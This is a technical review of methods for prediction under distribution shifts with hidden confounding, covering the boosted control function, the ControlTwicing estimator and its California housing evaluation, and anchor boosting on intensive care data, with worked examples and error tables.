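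It fails if some part of Z affects the outcome without affecting any covariate. For example, let X = Z1 + V and Y = X + Z2 + U, where Z1 and Z2 are independent. Z2 could be how generously a hospital records outcomes. X contains no information about Z2, so the error of every predictor based on X grows without limit as the variance of Z2 grows. An analyst can detect this problem in the training data if Z2 varies there, because Z2 then improves the prediction of Y even when X and V are known.

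### Building the predictor

Let R be a matrix whose p − q columns span the directions of X that Z does not move, so that RᵀM0 = 0. Multiplying the first equation by Rᵀ gives

RᵀX = RᵀV.

These combinations of the covariates contain information about V but not about Z. Unlike Z and V, they are also observable at test time.

Write γ0(V) for the control function E[U | V]. The boosted control function is

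f⋆(x) = f0(x) + E[γ0(V) | RᵀX = Rᵀx].

The residual of f⋆ is U − E[γ0(V) | RᵀV], which depends only on U and V. The equations therefore imply that its distribution is the same under all shifts in Z, so f⋆ is invariant. Invariance is stronger than independence of the residual and Z in the training data. The step function in the first section satisfied that independence but was not invariant.

If Z moves every direction of X, there is nothing to condition on, so f⋆ is the causal function. If Z has no effect on X, RᵀX contains the same information as X, so f⋆ is the ordinary regression function E[Y | X]. In the first section's example with a covariate X2 that Z does not move, the formula gives X1 + X2, the invariant most predictive function found there.

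The added term need not be linear, as the next example will show.

### Two covariates that move together

Let

X1 = Z + V1

X2 = Z + V2

Y = X1 + V1 + noise

where Z, V1, V2 and the noise are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Z raises both covariates by the same amount, so it leaves their difference X1 − X2 = V1 − V2 unchanged. The control function is V1. If the difference is d, the best guess is that V1 accounts for half of it, so E[V1 | V1 − V2 = d] = d/2. The boosted control function is therefore

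x1 + (x1 − x2)/2 = 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

(If the confounding entered Y as V1² − 1 instead of V1, the added term would be d²/4 − 1/2.)

The same data could come from a model in which X2 affects the outcome and X1 does not. Since X1 = X2 + V1 − V2, we can also write

Y = X2 + 2V1 − V2 + noise.

Now the causal function is x2 and the control function is 2V1 − V2. The conditional mean of the control function given the difference d = x1 − x2 is 1.5d. The boosted control function is therefore x2 + 1.5(x1 − x2), which is again 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

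The boosted control function has residual (V1 + V2)/2 + noise, with variance 1.5. The causal function x1 has residual V1 + noise, with variance 2. The least squares fit to the training data is (5x1 − x2)/3, and its residual contains −Z/3. If Z has standard deviation k, its mean squared error is 1 + (2 + k²)/9.

| Standard deviation of Z | Least squares from training | Causal function x1 | Boosted control function | Lowest possible error at this standard deviation |
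|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 1.33 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 12.33 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

Least squares has a lower error than the boosted control function until the standard deviation of Z reaches about 1.6. When the standard deviation is 5, the error of least squares is 4, more than 2.5 times that of the boosted control function.

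Nothing in the table depends on the linearity of f0. If the outcome were sin(X1)·X2 + V1 + noise, all three predictors would contain the term sin(x1)·x2, which would cancel from their residuals and leave the same errors. (Least squares here means the full regression function E[Y | X], which would no longer be linear.)

### Why the training data determine it

Suppose f(X) + γ(V) is another way to split the sum f0(X) + γ0(V), and let a(x) = f(x) − f0(x). By the argument in the previous section, under either set of conditions given there, a(x) is constant along the directions in which Z moves X, so it can depend only on Rᵀx.

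Any alternative split therefore adds some function a(Rᵀx) to the causal function and subtracts a(RᵀV) from the control function. Conditioning on RᵀX = Rᵀx determines RᵀV, so the subtracted term has conditional mean a(Rᵀx). The two terms cancel when we compute f⋆, which is therefore unchanged.

In the example, every function of the form cx1 + (1 − c)x2 is a possible causal function, with error 1 + (2 − c)² + (1 − c)². The error is 6 at c = 0, 2 at c = 1, and reaches its minimum of 1.5 at c = 1.5. The boosted control function is the possible causal function with this lowest error. A method that returned an arbitrary possible causal function could be invariant to shifts in Z and still predict badly.

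As with X1 + X2 in the first section, the slopes are not causal effects. The data are compatible with a positive, negative or zero effect of X2.

### The price of invariance

On the training distribution, no predictor has a lower error than E[Y | X], which is

f0(x) + E[γ0(V) | X = x].

It uses all the information that X contains about the confounding, whereas f⋆ uses only the information in RᵀX. The difference between their errors is

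E[(E[γ0(V) | X] − E[γ0(V) | RᵀX])²].

This is the loss in predictive accuracy from requiring invariance (Proposition 13 in the preprint). It is zero if all the useful information about the confounding is in the directions that Z does not affect.

In the example, the extra error is 1/(4k² + 2) when Z has standard deviation k. In training, where k = 1, it is 1/6. It falls as Z becomes more variable, because a high value of X1 + X2 then gives more information about Z and less about V1. It is largest at k = 0, where the covariates reveal V1 exactly, but even there it is only 0.5.

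A similar calculation shows that f⋆ is never worse than the causal function under a shift in Z. Its error is lower by the variance of E[γ0(V) | RᵀV], which is 0.5 in the example. The two errors are equal only if the directions that Z does not move do not help predict the control function.

### Worst-case optimality

Gnecco and colleagues prove that f⋆ is worst-case optimal if the set of test distributions is sufficiently heterogeneous (Theorem 15 and Assumption 5 in the preprint). This means that the set contains distributions for which the price of invariance is arbitrarily close to zero.

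The proof is short. Let c be the error of f⋆, which is the same for every distribution in the set.

1. Under a given test distribution, the lowest error any function can have is c minus the price of invariance for that distribution.
2. The worst-case risk of any function is therefore at least c minus the smallest price in the set.
3. Since the price can be arbitrarily close to zero, the worst-case risk of any function is at least c.

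The boosted control function has worst-case risk c, so no function can have a lower worst-case risk. An invariant function has the same error in training and under every shift, and this error cannot be below c. So f⋆ is the invariant most predictive function.

Proposition 14 shows that a sequence of ever stronger shifts in Z gives sufficient heterogeneity. As Z spreads out, its contribution to X eventually obscures V in every direction that Z moves X, so only RᵀX still carries information about V. The spread must increase in all these directions. If Z has two components and only one becomes more variable, X may still carry useful information about V in the direction moved by the other.

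The argument also works when each test distribution fixes Z at a single value instead of drawing it at random, as long as any value is possible. A forecaster who knew the value could compute V exactly and do better than f⋆, but one who doesn't know it must choose a single predictor for all values. That predictor's largest error is at least its average error over a widely spread collection of values, and this average cannot be much below c.

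In many applications the shifts are bounded, and f⋆ is then generally not optimal. By the second step of the proof, its worst-case risk still exceeds the best attainable worst-case risk by at most the smallest gap, across the distributions in the set, between the risk of f⋆ and the lowest risk attainable under that distribution. In the example, this gap is 1/18, or about 0.06, if the standard deviation of Z can be at most 2. A forecaster who isn't sure about the bound therefore loses very little by choosing the boosted control function. With a bound of 0.5, however, the loss is 1/3, and a predictor that exploits more of the confounding is better.

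HSIC-X-pen, the penalised version of HSIC-X, similarly aims to minimise prediction error among functions whose residuals are independent of Z. In the example, the best such linear predictor is also 1.5x1 − 0.5x2. But the guarantee that Saengkyongam and colleagues give for it requires the set to contain an intervention that removes the confounding. No shift in Z removes it when X = M0Z + V, because X always contains V. In the example, the correlation between X1 and V1 falls from 0.71 in training to 0.20 when Z has standard deviation 5 and 0.10 when it has standard deviation 10, but it never reaches zero. The theorem for the boosted control function needs the confounding to vanish only in the limit, so it is better suited to problems where Z shifts and the rest of the process stays the same.

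### What the theorem takes as known

The theorem concerns the exact function f⋆, which the training distribution determines only at covariate values that can occur in training, so the guarantee is useful for dominated shifts. If V is Gaussian, every shift in Z is dominated, but training data can still be very scarce where the forecaster needs them, as in the previous section. In the example, when Z has standard deviation 5, X1 + X2 is more than three training standard deviations from its mean in about 47% of test observations, compared with about 0.3% of training observations.

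The theorem also assumes R is known, and small mistakes in R matter when shifts are strong. Suppose Z moves X2 by 1.1 times as much as X1, but the forecaster still uses 1.5x1 − 0.5x2. The residual now contains 0.05Z, and the error is 1.5 + 0.0025k². At k = 5 the error is only 1.56, but at k = 30 it is 3.75, well above the causal function's 2. If Z has standard deviation 1 in the training sample, the estimate of M0 can easily be off by 0.1, as it is here.

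### Nonlinear and categorical effects of Z

The first equation may contain known nonlinear transformations of Z. If Z enters X through Z and Z², for instance, we can treat them as two exogenous variables. The cost is that the model then allows Z and Z² to shift separately, which is impossible, so the predictor can be too conservative. Let

X1 = Z + V1

X2 = Z² + V2

Y = f0(X) + V1 + noise

with independent errors of variance 1. Neither covariate nor any linear combination of them is free of Z, so f⋆ is the causal function, with error 2. But suppose Z is always between 5 and 10 at test time. The square root of X2 is then close to Z, and x1 − √x2 is close to V1. Adding it to the causal function reduces the error to about 1.01. Strong shifts do not hide V1 here because Z can move the covariates only along a curve, so sufficient heterogeneity fails.

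As with NILE, an effect of Z that changes outside Z's training range can do more harm. Suppose Z affects X2 only when Z exceeds 2, and Z never exceeded 2 in training. X2 then appears unaffected by Z, so the boosted control function uses it without restriction.

If Z is a label such as a hospital, M0Z is the average of X in that hospital, and R contains the combinations of covariates whose averages are the same in all training hospitals. With three hospitals and ten covariates, the averages can differ in at most two directions. The method assumes that they stay fixed in the other eight. The guarantee therefore covers a new hospital only if its averages differ from the old ones in the same two directions, and a real hospital is unlikely to meet this condition exactly. More training hospitals reveal more directions in which the covariates can shift, so f⋆ relies on fewer combinations and its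 guarantee covers more new hospitals. If the averages differ in all ten directions, f⋆ is the causal function.

### Shifts in directions unseen in training

Suppose an intervention raises X2 by s at test time without changing X1. The prediction 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 then falls by s/2. If the true equation is Y = X1 + V1 + noise, the outcome does not change, so the error rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + s²/4. The causal function x1 still has an error of 2, so it predicts better once s exceeds about 1.4.

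The training data are equally compatible with the equation Y = X2 + 2V1 − V2 + noise, under which the outcome rises by s. The predictor x1 then has error 2 + s², and the boosted control function has error 1.5 + 2.25s². The difference between the two equations matters because X2 shifts, and no amount of training data can distinguish them, so it would be wrong to conclude that the forecaster should have used x1.

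Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem for linear models. Their covariates are the sum of a shift, whose distribution varies between environments, and an error V, whose distribution doesn't. The forecaster has a bound on the size and direction of the test shift, in the form of a matrix M such that the second moment of the shift is at most M. If f0(x) = β·x, the worst-case optimal slopes are

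β + (M + Cov(V))⁻¹ Cov(V, U).

In the example, the formula gives the least squares slopes, 5/3 and −1/3, if M allows both covariates to shift together with variance 1. As the allowed variance grows, the slopes approach 1.5 and −0.5. If M allows unlimited shifts in every direction, the second term vanishes and the formula gives the causal slopes.

A forecaster can use the formula when all the models that fit the training data give the same answer, which happens when the test shifts stay in the directions seen in training. For other shifts, the answer depends on which model is true. Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as a predictor's largest error over all permitted shifts and all models that fit the training data. The minimum of this risk over all predictors is the best guarantee any method could give.

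We can compute this minimum in the example if we assume that neither covariate has a negative effect on the outcome. The causal function is then cx1 + (1 − c)x2 with c between 0 and 1. Because Z may shift without limit, the slopes of any useful predictor must add up to 1. X2 may also shift on its own by up to S in either direction.

| Largest separate shift in X2 | Worst error of 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | Worst error of x1 | Best predictor | Its worst error |
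|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 3 | x1 | 3 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 6 | (x1 + x2)/2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 21.75 | 11 | (x1 + x2)/2 | 5.75 |

For large shifts, the best predictor uses the midpoint between the smallest and largest possible effects of X2. The error still grows with S, because the true effect may be at either end. Without a limit on the effect of X2, every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk, so the guarantee depends on knowledge from outside the data.

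Kostin and colleagues prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in such partially identified settings. In their experiments on gene expression data, these methods fell further behind a predictor that minimised the estimated worst-case robust risk as the share of test data from unseen environments increased. Their optimality result covers only linear models, so the experiment is the main evidence that the approach is useful when the model is only approximately right. A nonlinear version would need to limit the possible functions a(Rᵀx), which is much harder than limiting a few slopes.

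Unlabelled test data can reveal that the guarantee no longer applies, because the assumptions of the boosted control function imply that RᵀX has the same distribution in training and at test time. In the example, a forecaster who collects 100 new pairs of covariates can check whether X1 − X2 still has mean 0 and variance 2. A separate shift of 1 in X2 would move the mean by seven standard errors. The check cannot show how the outcome responds to the shift. Kostin and colleagues also point out that test covariates can be used to bound the shift.

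### Changes in the errors

The guarantee requires the joint distribution of U and V to stay the same. This is often doubtful because, for example, patients at a new hospital may be more severely ill.

If the variance of V2 rises from 1 to 9 in the example, the difference X1 − X2 becomes a poor measure of V1. The boosted control function's error rises from 1.5 to 3.5, while the causal function's error stays at 2. The variance of X1 − X2 rises from 2 to 10, so a forecaster could detect this change from the covariates.

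A change in the strength of the confounding is harder to notice. Let Y = X1 + hV1 + noise, with h = 1 in training. The causal function has error 1 + h², and the boosted control function has error 1.5 + h² − h, which is lower when h > 0.5. If the confounding disappears (h = 0), the causal function has error 1 and the boosted control function 1.5. If the confounding reverses to h = −1, the errors are 2 and 3.5. The covariates have the same distribution in all these cases, so detecting the change requires outcomes from the test population.

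*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that shifts in hidden confounding drive the distribution changes in real tabular data, and that existing methods for generalization often do poorly on such data. If this is generally true, the boosted control function's assumption about U and V is a more serious weakness than its assumption about strong shifts in Z. The causal function is also vulnerable because its error depends on the variance of U, but it does not use the covariates to predict U.

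### Covariates caused by the outcome

Some covariates are consequences of the outcome, such as the symptoms of a disease that a doctor wants to diagnose. In a linear model, this causes no difficulty. Suppose X1 = Z + V1 and Y = X1 + V1 + noise as before, but the second covariate is now X3 = Y + V3, where V3 is independent of everything else and has variance 1. Substituting the equation for Y gives

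X3 = Z + 2V1 + noise + V3,

which again has the form of a shift plus an error. The difference X3 − X1 equals V1 + noise + V3 and does not contain Z. The boosted control function is x1 + (2/3)(x3 − x1), and its error is 2/3, a third of the causal function's error. The symptom is a very useful predictor, and shifts in Z don't make it less reliable.

This no longer works if the causal function is nonlinear. With Y = X1² + V1 + noise, the equation for X3 contains (Z + V1)² and therefore the product of Z and V1. A change in Z now affects the spread of X3 as well as its mean, so X = M0Z + V no longer holds. An invariant predictor with error 2/3 still exists, x1² + (2/3)(x3 − x1²), but it relies on the nonlinear combination x3 − x1², and the boosted control function uses only linear combinations. Gnecco and colleagues leave open the case where Y affects X.

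They also leave open what to do when Z affects X non-additively. For example, hospitals may differ in how precisely they measure X2, so that the variance of V2 depends on Z. The first regression would still estimate M0 correctly, since the average of X is still linear in Z, and X1 − X2 would still have mean zero in every hospital. But how well X1 − X2 measures V1 would vary between hospitals. An analyst can check for this by testing whether the residuals of the first regression are independent of Z, as the model requires. The test can only find differences among the training hospitals. A new hospital with much less precise equipment would still cause the same loss of accuracy as the rise in the variance of V2 described above.

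## Estimating the boosted control function: simulations and California housing

The guarantee for the boosted control function f⋆ applies to the exact function, but a forecaster must estimate it from a finite sample. Gnecco and colleagues propose the ControlTwicing algorithm for this, which works with standard regression methods such as random forests and gradient boosting. They test it on simulated data and on California house prices.

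### The steps of the estimator

1. Regress X on Z with a penalty on the rank of the coefficient matrix, by minimising ‖X − ZMᵀ‖² + λ·rank(M). This gives M̂, an estimate of M0.
2. Keep the residuals X − M̂Z as estimates of the covariate errors V.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of M̂. The singular vectors with singular value zero give the directions of X that Z does not move, which form the matrix R̂.
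4. Alternate between fitting the control function and fitting f0, each time to the part of Y that the other does not explain.
5. Regress the estimated confounding on R̂ᵀX and add the result to the estimate of f0.

A singular value decomposition splits the effect of Z on X into effects in perpendicular directions, and each singular value is the strength of one of them. Because of sampling error, an ordinary regression almost never gives a singular value of exactly zero, so Z would appear to move X in as many directions as possible. The penalty corrects this by keeping a direction only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ.

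Weak effects are hard to tell from chance. Suppose there are 1,000 observations, and the exogenous variables and covariate errors are independent with variance 1. A direction with singular value 1 reduces the squared error by about 1,000, but one with singular value 0.1 reduces it by about 10. If five exogenous variables have no effect on ten covariates, the best-fitting direction still reduces the squared error by about 20. A penalty large enough to exclude directions that fit by chance may also exclude a real but weak effect.

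If the estimated rank is too low, the method uses a direction that Z moves, and the predictor is no longer invariant. When the estimated rank is zero, the method is ordinary least squares. If the estimated rank is too high, the method discards useful information about the confounding. It also has to separate f0 from the control function along a direction that Z moves only by chance, so this part of the estimate is mostly noise.

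### What the loop does

ControlTwicing is named after twicing, the statistician John Tukey's term for smoothing the residuals of a fit and adding the result back. The two-covariate example from the previous section shows why a step is still needed after the loop. In that example, X1 = Z + V1, X2 = Z + V2, Y = X1 + V1 + noise and f⋆ is 1.5x1 − 0.5x2. Suppose the sample is very large, both fits are linear and the loop starts with the control function. Regressing Y on V1 and V2 gives 2V1. The remainder is Z plus noise, and regressing it on the covariates gives (x1 + x2)/3. The second round changes this to 4(x1 + x2)/9, and further rounds approach (x1 + x2)/2, which differs from f⋆.

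This limit is not the causal function x1, but it is one of the functions that the training data allow. The corresponding control function is 1.5V1 − 0.5V2, whose expected value given V1 − V2 is V1 − V2. The last step of the algorithm therefore adds x1 − x2, and

(x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2) = 1.5x1 − 0.5x2,

which is f⋆. A different starting point could lead to a different split, but the last step would give the same predictor.

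Stopping too early increases the error more under strong shifts than in training. After two rounds, the predictor's residual still contains Z/9. The error is 1.63 in training, but if Z has standard deviation 10 at test time, it is about 2.85 instead of 1.5.

A weaker instrument requires more rounds. With one covariate X = sZ + V, each round multiplies the remaining error in the slope by 1/(1 + s²). At s = 1 the error halves every round, so four rounds remove 94% of it. At s = 0.1, removing 90% takes about 230 rounds. Flexible regression methods add another difficulty because they smooth or shrink each fit, and the other function can then absorb the part left out.

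### How errors accumulate

Errors in each step carry over into later steps. An error in M̂ leaves some of Z in the estimates of V and tilts R̂. The loop then attributes part of the causal function to the confounding, or part of the confounding to the causal function, and the last regression can correct this only along the unmoved directions.

The damage is greatest when the smallest non-zero singular value is small, because Z is then a weak instrument in that direction. Gnecco and colleagues examine this in an experiment with a matrix of rank 5 and 50 repetitions. The one-covariate example gives a sense of the sizes. Let X = sZ + V and Y = X + 2V + noise, with 1,000 observations and Z of variance 1 in training. Since Z moves the only covariate, f⋆ is the causal function, with error 5. If Z has standard deviation k at test time, estimating the slope raises this error by approximately

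0.005(k² + 1/s²).

The term 1/s² does not depend on the shift, so a weak instrument reduces accuracy even without a shift. With several moved directions, each has such a term, and the term for the smallest singular value is the largest. The table ignores sampling error in least squares, which is small.

| Singular value s | Least squares, k = 1 | Least squares, k = 10 | Estimated f⋆, k = 1 | Estimated f⋆, k = 10 |
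|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 102 | 5.01 | 5.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 31.3 | 5.06 | 5.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 4.92 | 5.51 | 6.00 |

At s = 0.1, least squares predicts better than the estimated f⋆ even when Z is ten times as variable as in training, and f⋆ becomes better only at k of about 11. Z has so little effect on X that shifts in Z add little to the error of least squares, while correcting for confounding adds a lot of error. Dropping a weak direction from M̂ can therefore be sensible, unless the forecaster expects extreme shifts.

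### The main simulation

In their main simulation, Gnecco and colleagues use ten covariates, five exogenous variables and 1,000 training observations. They estimate the functions with random forests and test them on data where the standard deviation of the exogenous variables is up to ten times its training value. The comparison includes least squares, the true causal function and the theoretical optimum, f⋆, and is repeated for matrices M0 of different ranks.

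The true causal function serves as a benchmark, but no forecaster could compute it in this design because the five exogenous variables leave at least five directions in the ten-dimensional covariate space unchanged.

The preprint shows the errors as curves and does not tabulate them. But a linear model with the same dimensions gives an idea of how the rank should matter. Suppose the ten covariate errors are independent with variance 1, the control function is linear with variance 1, and the remaining noise in Y also has variance 1. Z moves randomly chosen perpendicular directions, each with singular value 1. The causal function then has error 2 at every rank and under every shift. The other errors are, on average over the choice of directions:

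| Rank of M0 | Least squares in training | Least squares at ten times the training spread | Exact f⋆ | f⋆ estimated from 1,000 observations, at ten times the training spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 8.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The last column is a large-sample approximation that assumes a linear fit and a known rank, so it is optimistic for random forests. At rank 1, nine of the ten directions are safe, and f⋆ can use 90% of the variation in the confounding. At rank 5 it can use only half. Estimation also gets harder as the rank rises, because each moved direction adds a slope whose error grows with the shift. At rank 5 and the strongest shift, the estimated f⋆ is slightly worse than the true causal function but still about six times better than least squares.

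At higher ranks, least squares also becomes worse than the causal function under smaller shifts. This happens when the spread of Z reaches 6.2 times its training value at rank 1 and 2.6 times at rank 5. The exact f⋆ outperforms least squares from about 1.7 times the training value, whatever the rank.

Random forests have a separate problem under strong shifts, because their predictions are constant outside the training range. If X = Z + V with independent standard Gaussian Z and V, the largest of 1,000 training values of X is typically about 4.6. If the standard deviation of Z is ten times as large in the test data, roughly 65% of test values are farther from zero than that. If f0 keeps rising there, a forest can't predict the rise, whether or not it adjusts for confounding. A simulation with a shift this strong can therefore measure how well the adjustment works only if f0 levels off or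 the regression method extrapolates it correctly.

### California house prices

The real-data study uses data on 20,640 census block groups in California. According to *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees* (2023), the data come from the 1990 census, and a block group typically has between 600 and 3,000 residents. The outcome is the median house value. The usual covariates are median income, median house age, average numbers of rooms and bedrooms, population and average household size.

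Gnecco and colleagues use latitude and longitude as the exogenous variables. They train on one part of the state and test on another, using several geographic splits and 10 repetitions. They use gradient boosting as the regression method for both the boosted control function and least squares. The boosted control function had lower error on some splits and about the same error on the others.

If confounding is weak, or if the covariates differ little between two regions in the directions in which location shifts them, f⋆ and least squares should perform about equally, so ties are not evidence against the method. The splits where the method outperforms least squares are more informative, but they do not establish that the gain arises for the reason the theory gives.

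### Does location fit the model?

Location helps to predict prices. *ControlBurn* (2022) introduces a tree-based feature selection method and applies it to the same data. Of eight variables, the method kept only median income, house age, latitude and longitude, and the fitted prices were highest in the northwest and lowest in the southeast.

This alone does not contradict the model, since location could improve predictions simply because it carries information about V, and the model also allows some direct linear effects.

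A linear effect is hard to believe, however. Prices peak around San Francisco and Los Angeles instead of rising steadily in one direction. Suppose the direct effect is Z² and X = Z + V. Then

Z² = (X − V)² = X² − 2XV + V²,

and the product XV cannot be split into a function of X and a function of V. ControlTwicing would approximate it by such a sum, and the approximation would change with the distribution of Z.

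The same product appears if a covariate's effect changes with location. *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees* lets the effects of income, house age and four other variables on the logarithm of the house value vary with latitude and longitude. *Covariate-dependent Nonparametric g-modeling for regression via infinite Mixture-of-Expertizing class* (2026) also lets the relation between prices and the other variables vary with the coordinates, on the grounds that California has distinct submarkets. Its model explained about 72% of the variation in prices, more than the alternatives tested. Neither analysis tests whether a single f0 would be enough, but both make it doubtful that an extra $10,000 of income has the same effect on prices in San Francisco as in the Central Valley.

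R̂ can be right even if location affects the covariates nonlinearly. For example, if average income and average house size both rise towards a city and fall beyond it, always in the same proportion, then the same combination of the two is unaffected by location everywhere. If the proportions differ in the test region, R̂ is wrong there. The estimates of V still depend on linearity, because without it they would contain part of the effect of location. With six covariates and two coordinates, the method treats at least four combinations of covariates as unrelated to location, which is a strong assumption for a state with coastal cities, farmland and mountain resorts.

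Independence is even less plausible. The unobserved causes of house prices include schools, jobs, building restrictions and distance to the sea, which all vary across California, so location is related to the hidden confounder. This relation may still be weak compared with the effect of location on the covariates, but then the method has to be justified by its performance rather than by the theorem.

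The way prices are recorded creates a further violation. The data cap prices at $500,000, and *Covariate-dependent Nonparametric g-modeling for regression via infinite Mixture-of-Expertizing class* excludes 965 block groups, nearly 5% of the total, because of this. Above the cap, the recorded price no longer responds to income or anything else. Since expensive houses are concentrated in certain places, the outcome error depends on location even if the true prices follow the model.

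### How much the comparison shows

The two methods use different learning rates in the housing study. In gradient boosting, the learning rate determines how much of each new fit is added to the predictor, so a low rate with few rounds gives a predictor that underfits. Such a predictor can look robust without any adjustment for confounding.

In the earlier one-covariate example, least squares has slope 2 and the causal slope is 1. Boosting a straight line for 20 rounds gives a slope of 1.76 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 1.28 at a rate of 0.05. If the variance of Z rises from 1 to 9, the errors are 7.7 and 4.7, compared with 11 for the full least squares fit. The lower learning rate removes more than half of the error, even though boosting never uses Z.

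A fair comparison would tune both methods in the same way or show results for a range of learning rates. Another useful check would be to shuffle the coordinates among the training blocks and rerun ControlTwicing with the same settings. Shuffled coordinates contain no information about the covariates, so any remaining advantage over least squares would come from the tuning.

The December 2024 version of the preprint does not compare the boosted control function with other robust methods on these data, so we cannot tell from its results whether the method is better than, say, anchor regression or a simpler model with fewer covariates. According to the abstract of the version published in 2026, Gnecco and colleagues compare the method with both robust approaches and ordinary risk minimisation.

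The 10 repetitions also provide little evidence of how the method would perform elsewhere. They all use the same map of California, and neighbouring blocks have similar prices, so there are far fewer independent geographic shifts than the 20,640 blocks might suggest.

Withholding the coordinates at test time is convenient for an experiment, but in practice a forecaster would know the location of every new house and could use it to predict prices, along with distances to cities and the coast. The boosted control function would be more useful where the exogenous variable really is missing at test time.

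## Hospital and tabular data: anchor boosting and ordinary boosting

Hospital data fit the theory better than house-price data, because the label identifying a new hospital is useless for prediction. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) use patient records from many hospitals to test anchor boosting, which extends anchor regression to decision trees. They compare it with ordinary boosting, a method forecasters already use, so the study measures what an exogenous variable adds. Abbavaram and colleagues argue that ordinary boosting handles hidden confounding by itself.

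### The anchor penalty

Anchor regression chooses the linear predictor f that minimises

‖Y − f(X)‖² + (γ − 1)‖P(Y − f(X))‖², with γ ≥ 1.

Here P(Y − f(X)) is the part of the residuals that a linear regression on Z can predict. If Z is a hospital label, this part is the mean residual in each patient's hospital. The second term therefore penalises predictions that are too high on average in some hospitals and too low in others. With γ = 1 the method is least squares, and as γ grows it approaches two-stage least squares.

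In the one-covariate example, where X = Z + V and Y = X + 2V + noise, the slope 1 + d has expected loss (2 − d)² + 1 + γd², which is smallest at d = 2/(1 + γ). For γ = 3 this gives the slope 1.5, which was worst-case optimal when the variance of Z could be at most 3. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), by Peter Bühlmann, gives the general result for linear models that the expected loss equals the predictor's worst-case risk over all shifts whose second moment is at most γ times that of the variation in training.

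A finite γ therefore suits bounded shifts, where full invariance would discard confounded information that is still worth using. Unbounded shifts require full invariance.

A finite γ also works when no invariant function exists, for example when a second exogenous variable affects Y but is unrelated to X. If that variable has variance 1, it adds γ to the loss of every predictor, so the best slope stays the same.

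Unlike the other methods, anchor regression allows Z to affect the hidden confounder. This matters for hospitals because some treat sicker patients than others. Suppose V = 0.5Z + e in the example, where e is independent of Z and has variance 1. The causal slope then leaves Z in the residual, and the slope's error is 5 + k² when Z has standard deviation k. A slope of 5/3 makes the effects of Z on treatment and on severity cancel, so its error is 2.78 for every k. This slope is reliable in a new hospital only if treatment and severity shift in the same proportion as in training, and it is not a causal effect.

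### From linear models to trees

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. In anchor boosting, the target for each patient is

residual + (γ − 1) × mean residual in the patient's hospital.

With γ = 4, a patient with a residual of 0.5 in a hospital with a mean residual of 0.2 has a target of 1.1. The extra weight on the hospital mean makes the next tree fit differences between hospitals more closely.

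A tree gives the same value to all patients in a leaf. Ordinary boosting for squared error sets this value to the leaf's average target, which would be too large here. For example, if a leaf contained exactly the patients of one hospital, the average target would be γ times their mean residual. Anchor boosting instead solves for the leaf values that together minimise the anchor loss, then adds a fraction of the tree, typically a tenth, to the predictor. Bühlmann had proposed a version that doesn't solve for the leaf values in this way. When Londschien and colleagues left out this step, the algorithm diverged for γ ≥ 50 even at a learning rate of 0.001.

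For yes-or-no outcomes, the method replaces the squared error with the negative log-likelihood of a probit model, and the residual with the gradient of the log-likelihood. The more common logistic model would make the loss non-convex. Training 1,000 trees on a million observations takes 30 to 60 seconds on a 32-core machine.

### Which guarantees survive

The equality between the anchor loss and the worst-case risk does not carry over to trees. According to Londschien and colleagues, the only formal result for anchor boosting is a very preliminary one by Bühlmann, which shows that the risk is constant under full invariance. There is no guarantee for finite γ, and γ has not been proven to represent the size of the shift, as it does when the equality holds.

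The anchor penalty has the same weakness as the moment restriction: a nonlinear function can have equal mean residuals in the training hospitals and still fail elsewhere. Suppose half of the patients come from a hospital with Z = −1 and half from one with Z = 1, and let

X = Z + V

Y = X + V² − 1 + noise

with independent standard Gaussian V and noise. Among quadratic functions, least squares selects x + (x² − 2)/3. Its mean residual is zero in both hospitals, so the anchor loss selects the same function however large γ is. The training error is 2.33, compared with 3 for the causal function. In a new hospital with Z = 3, the error is 13, while the causal function's is still 3.

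Londschien and colleagues rely on the constant predictions of trees outside the training range, which they consider a conservative way to handle shifts.

Another possible weakness is that a label with six values gives the penalty only six mean residuals to act on. Boosted trees may be able to identify a hospital from its covariates, such as which measurements are missing. They could then bring its mean residual close to zero with corrections that apply only to that hospital and don't help in a new one. This might explain why the penalty seemed to matter mainly in the early rounds of boosting.

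### Nine intensive care databases

The data contain about 10 million observations from 400,000 patients. The six core databases are eICU (207 hospitals in the United States), MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (two periods at one Boston hospital), HiRID (Switzerland), AUMCdb (Amsterdam) and SICdb (Salzburg). Three others are less similar: NWICU (12 hospitals around Chicago, with sparser records), PICdb (a children's hospital in China) and Zigong (patients with suspected infections at another Chinese hospital).

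The models predict the logarithms of blood creatinine 24 hours ahead and blood lactate 4 hours ahead. They also predict whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours or circulatory failure within 8 hours. Each model uses 100 to 200 covariates, and the exogenous variable is the database label. Londschien and colleagues train on five of the six core databases and test on the remaining one, repeating this for each core database. They also train on all six and test on the three dissimilar databases. The baseline is the same model with γ = 1, which is ordinary boosting or a regularised linear model.

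| Method and outcome | Target database | Approximate gain over γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor boosting, creatinine | eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III, NWICU | 1% lower mean squared error |
| Anchor boosting, creatinine | PICdb | 3% lower mean squared error |
| Linear anchor regression, creatinine | SICdb, Zigong, PICdb | 1% to 3% lower mean squared error |
| Anchor boosting, kidney injury | some of the databases | 1% higher area under the precision-recall curve |
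| Anchor boosting, kidney injury | PICdb | 4% higher area under the precision-recall curve |

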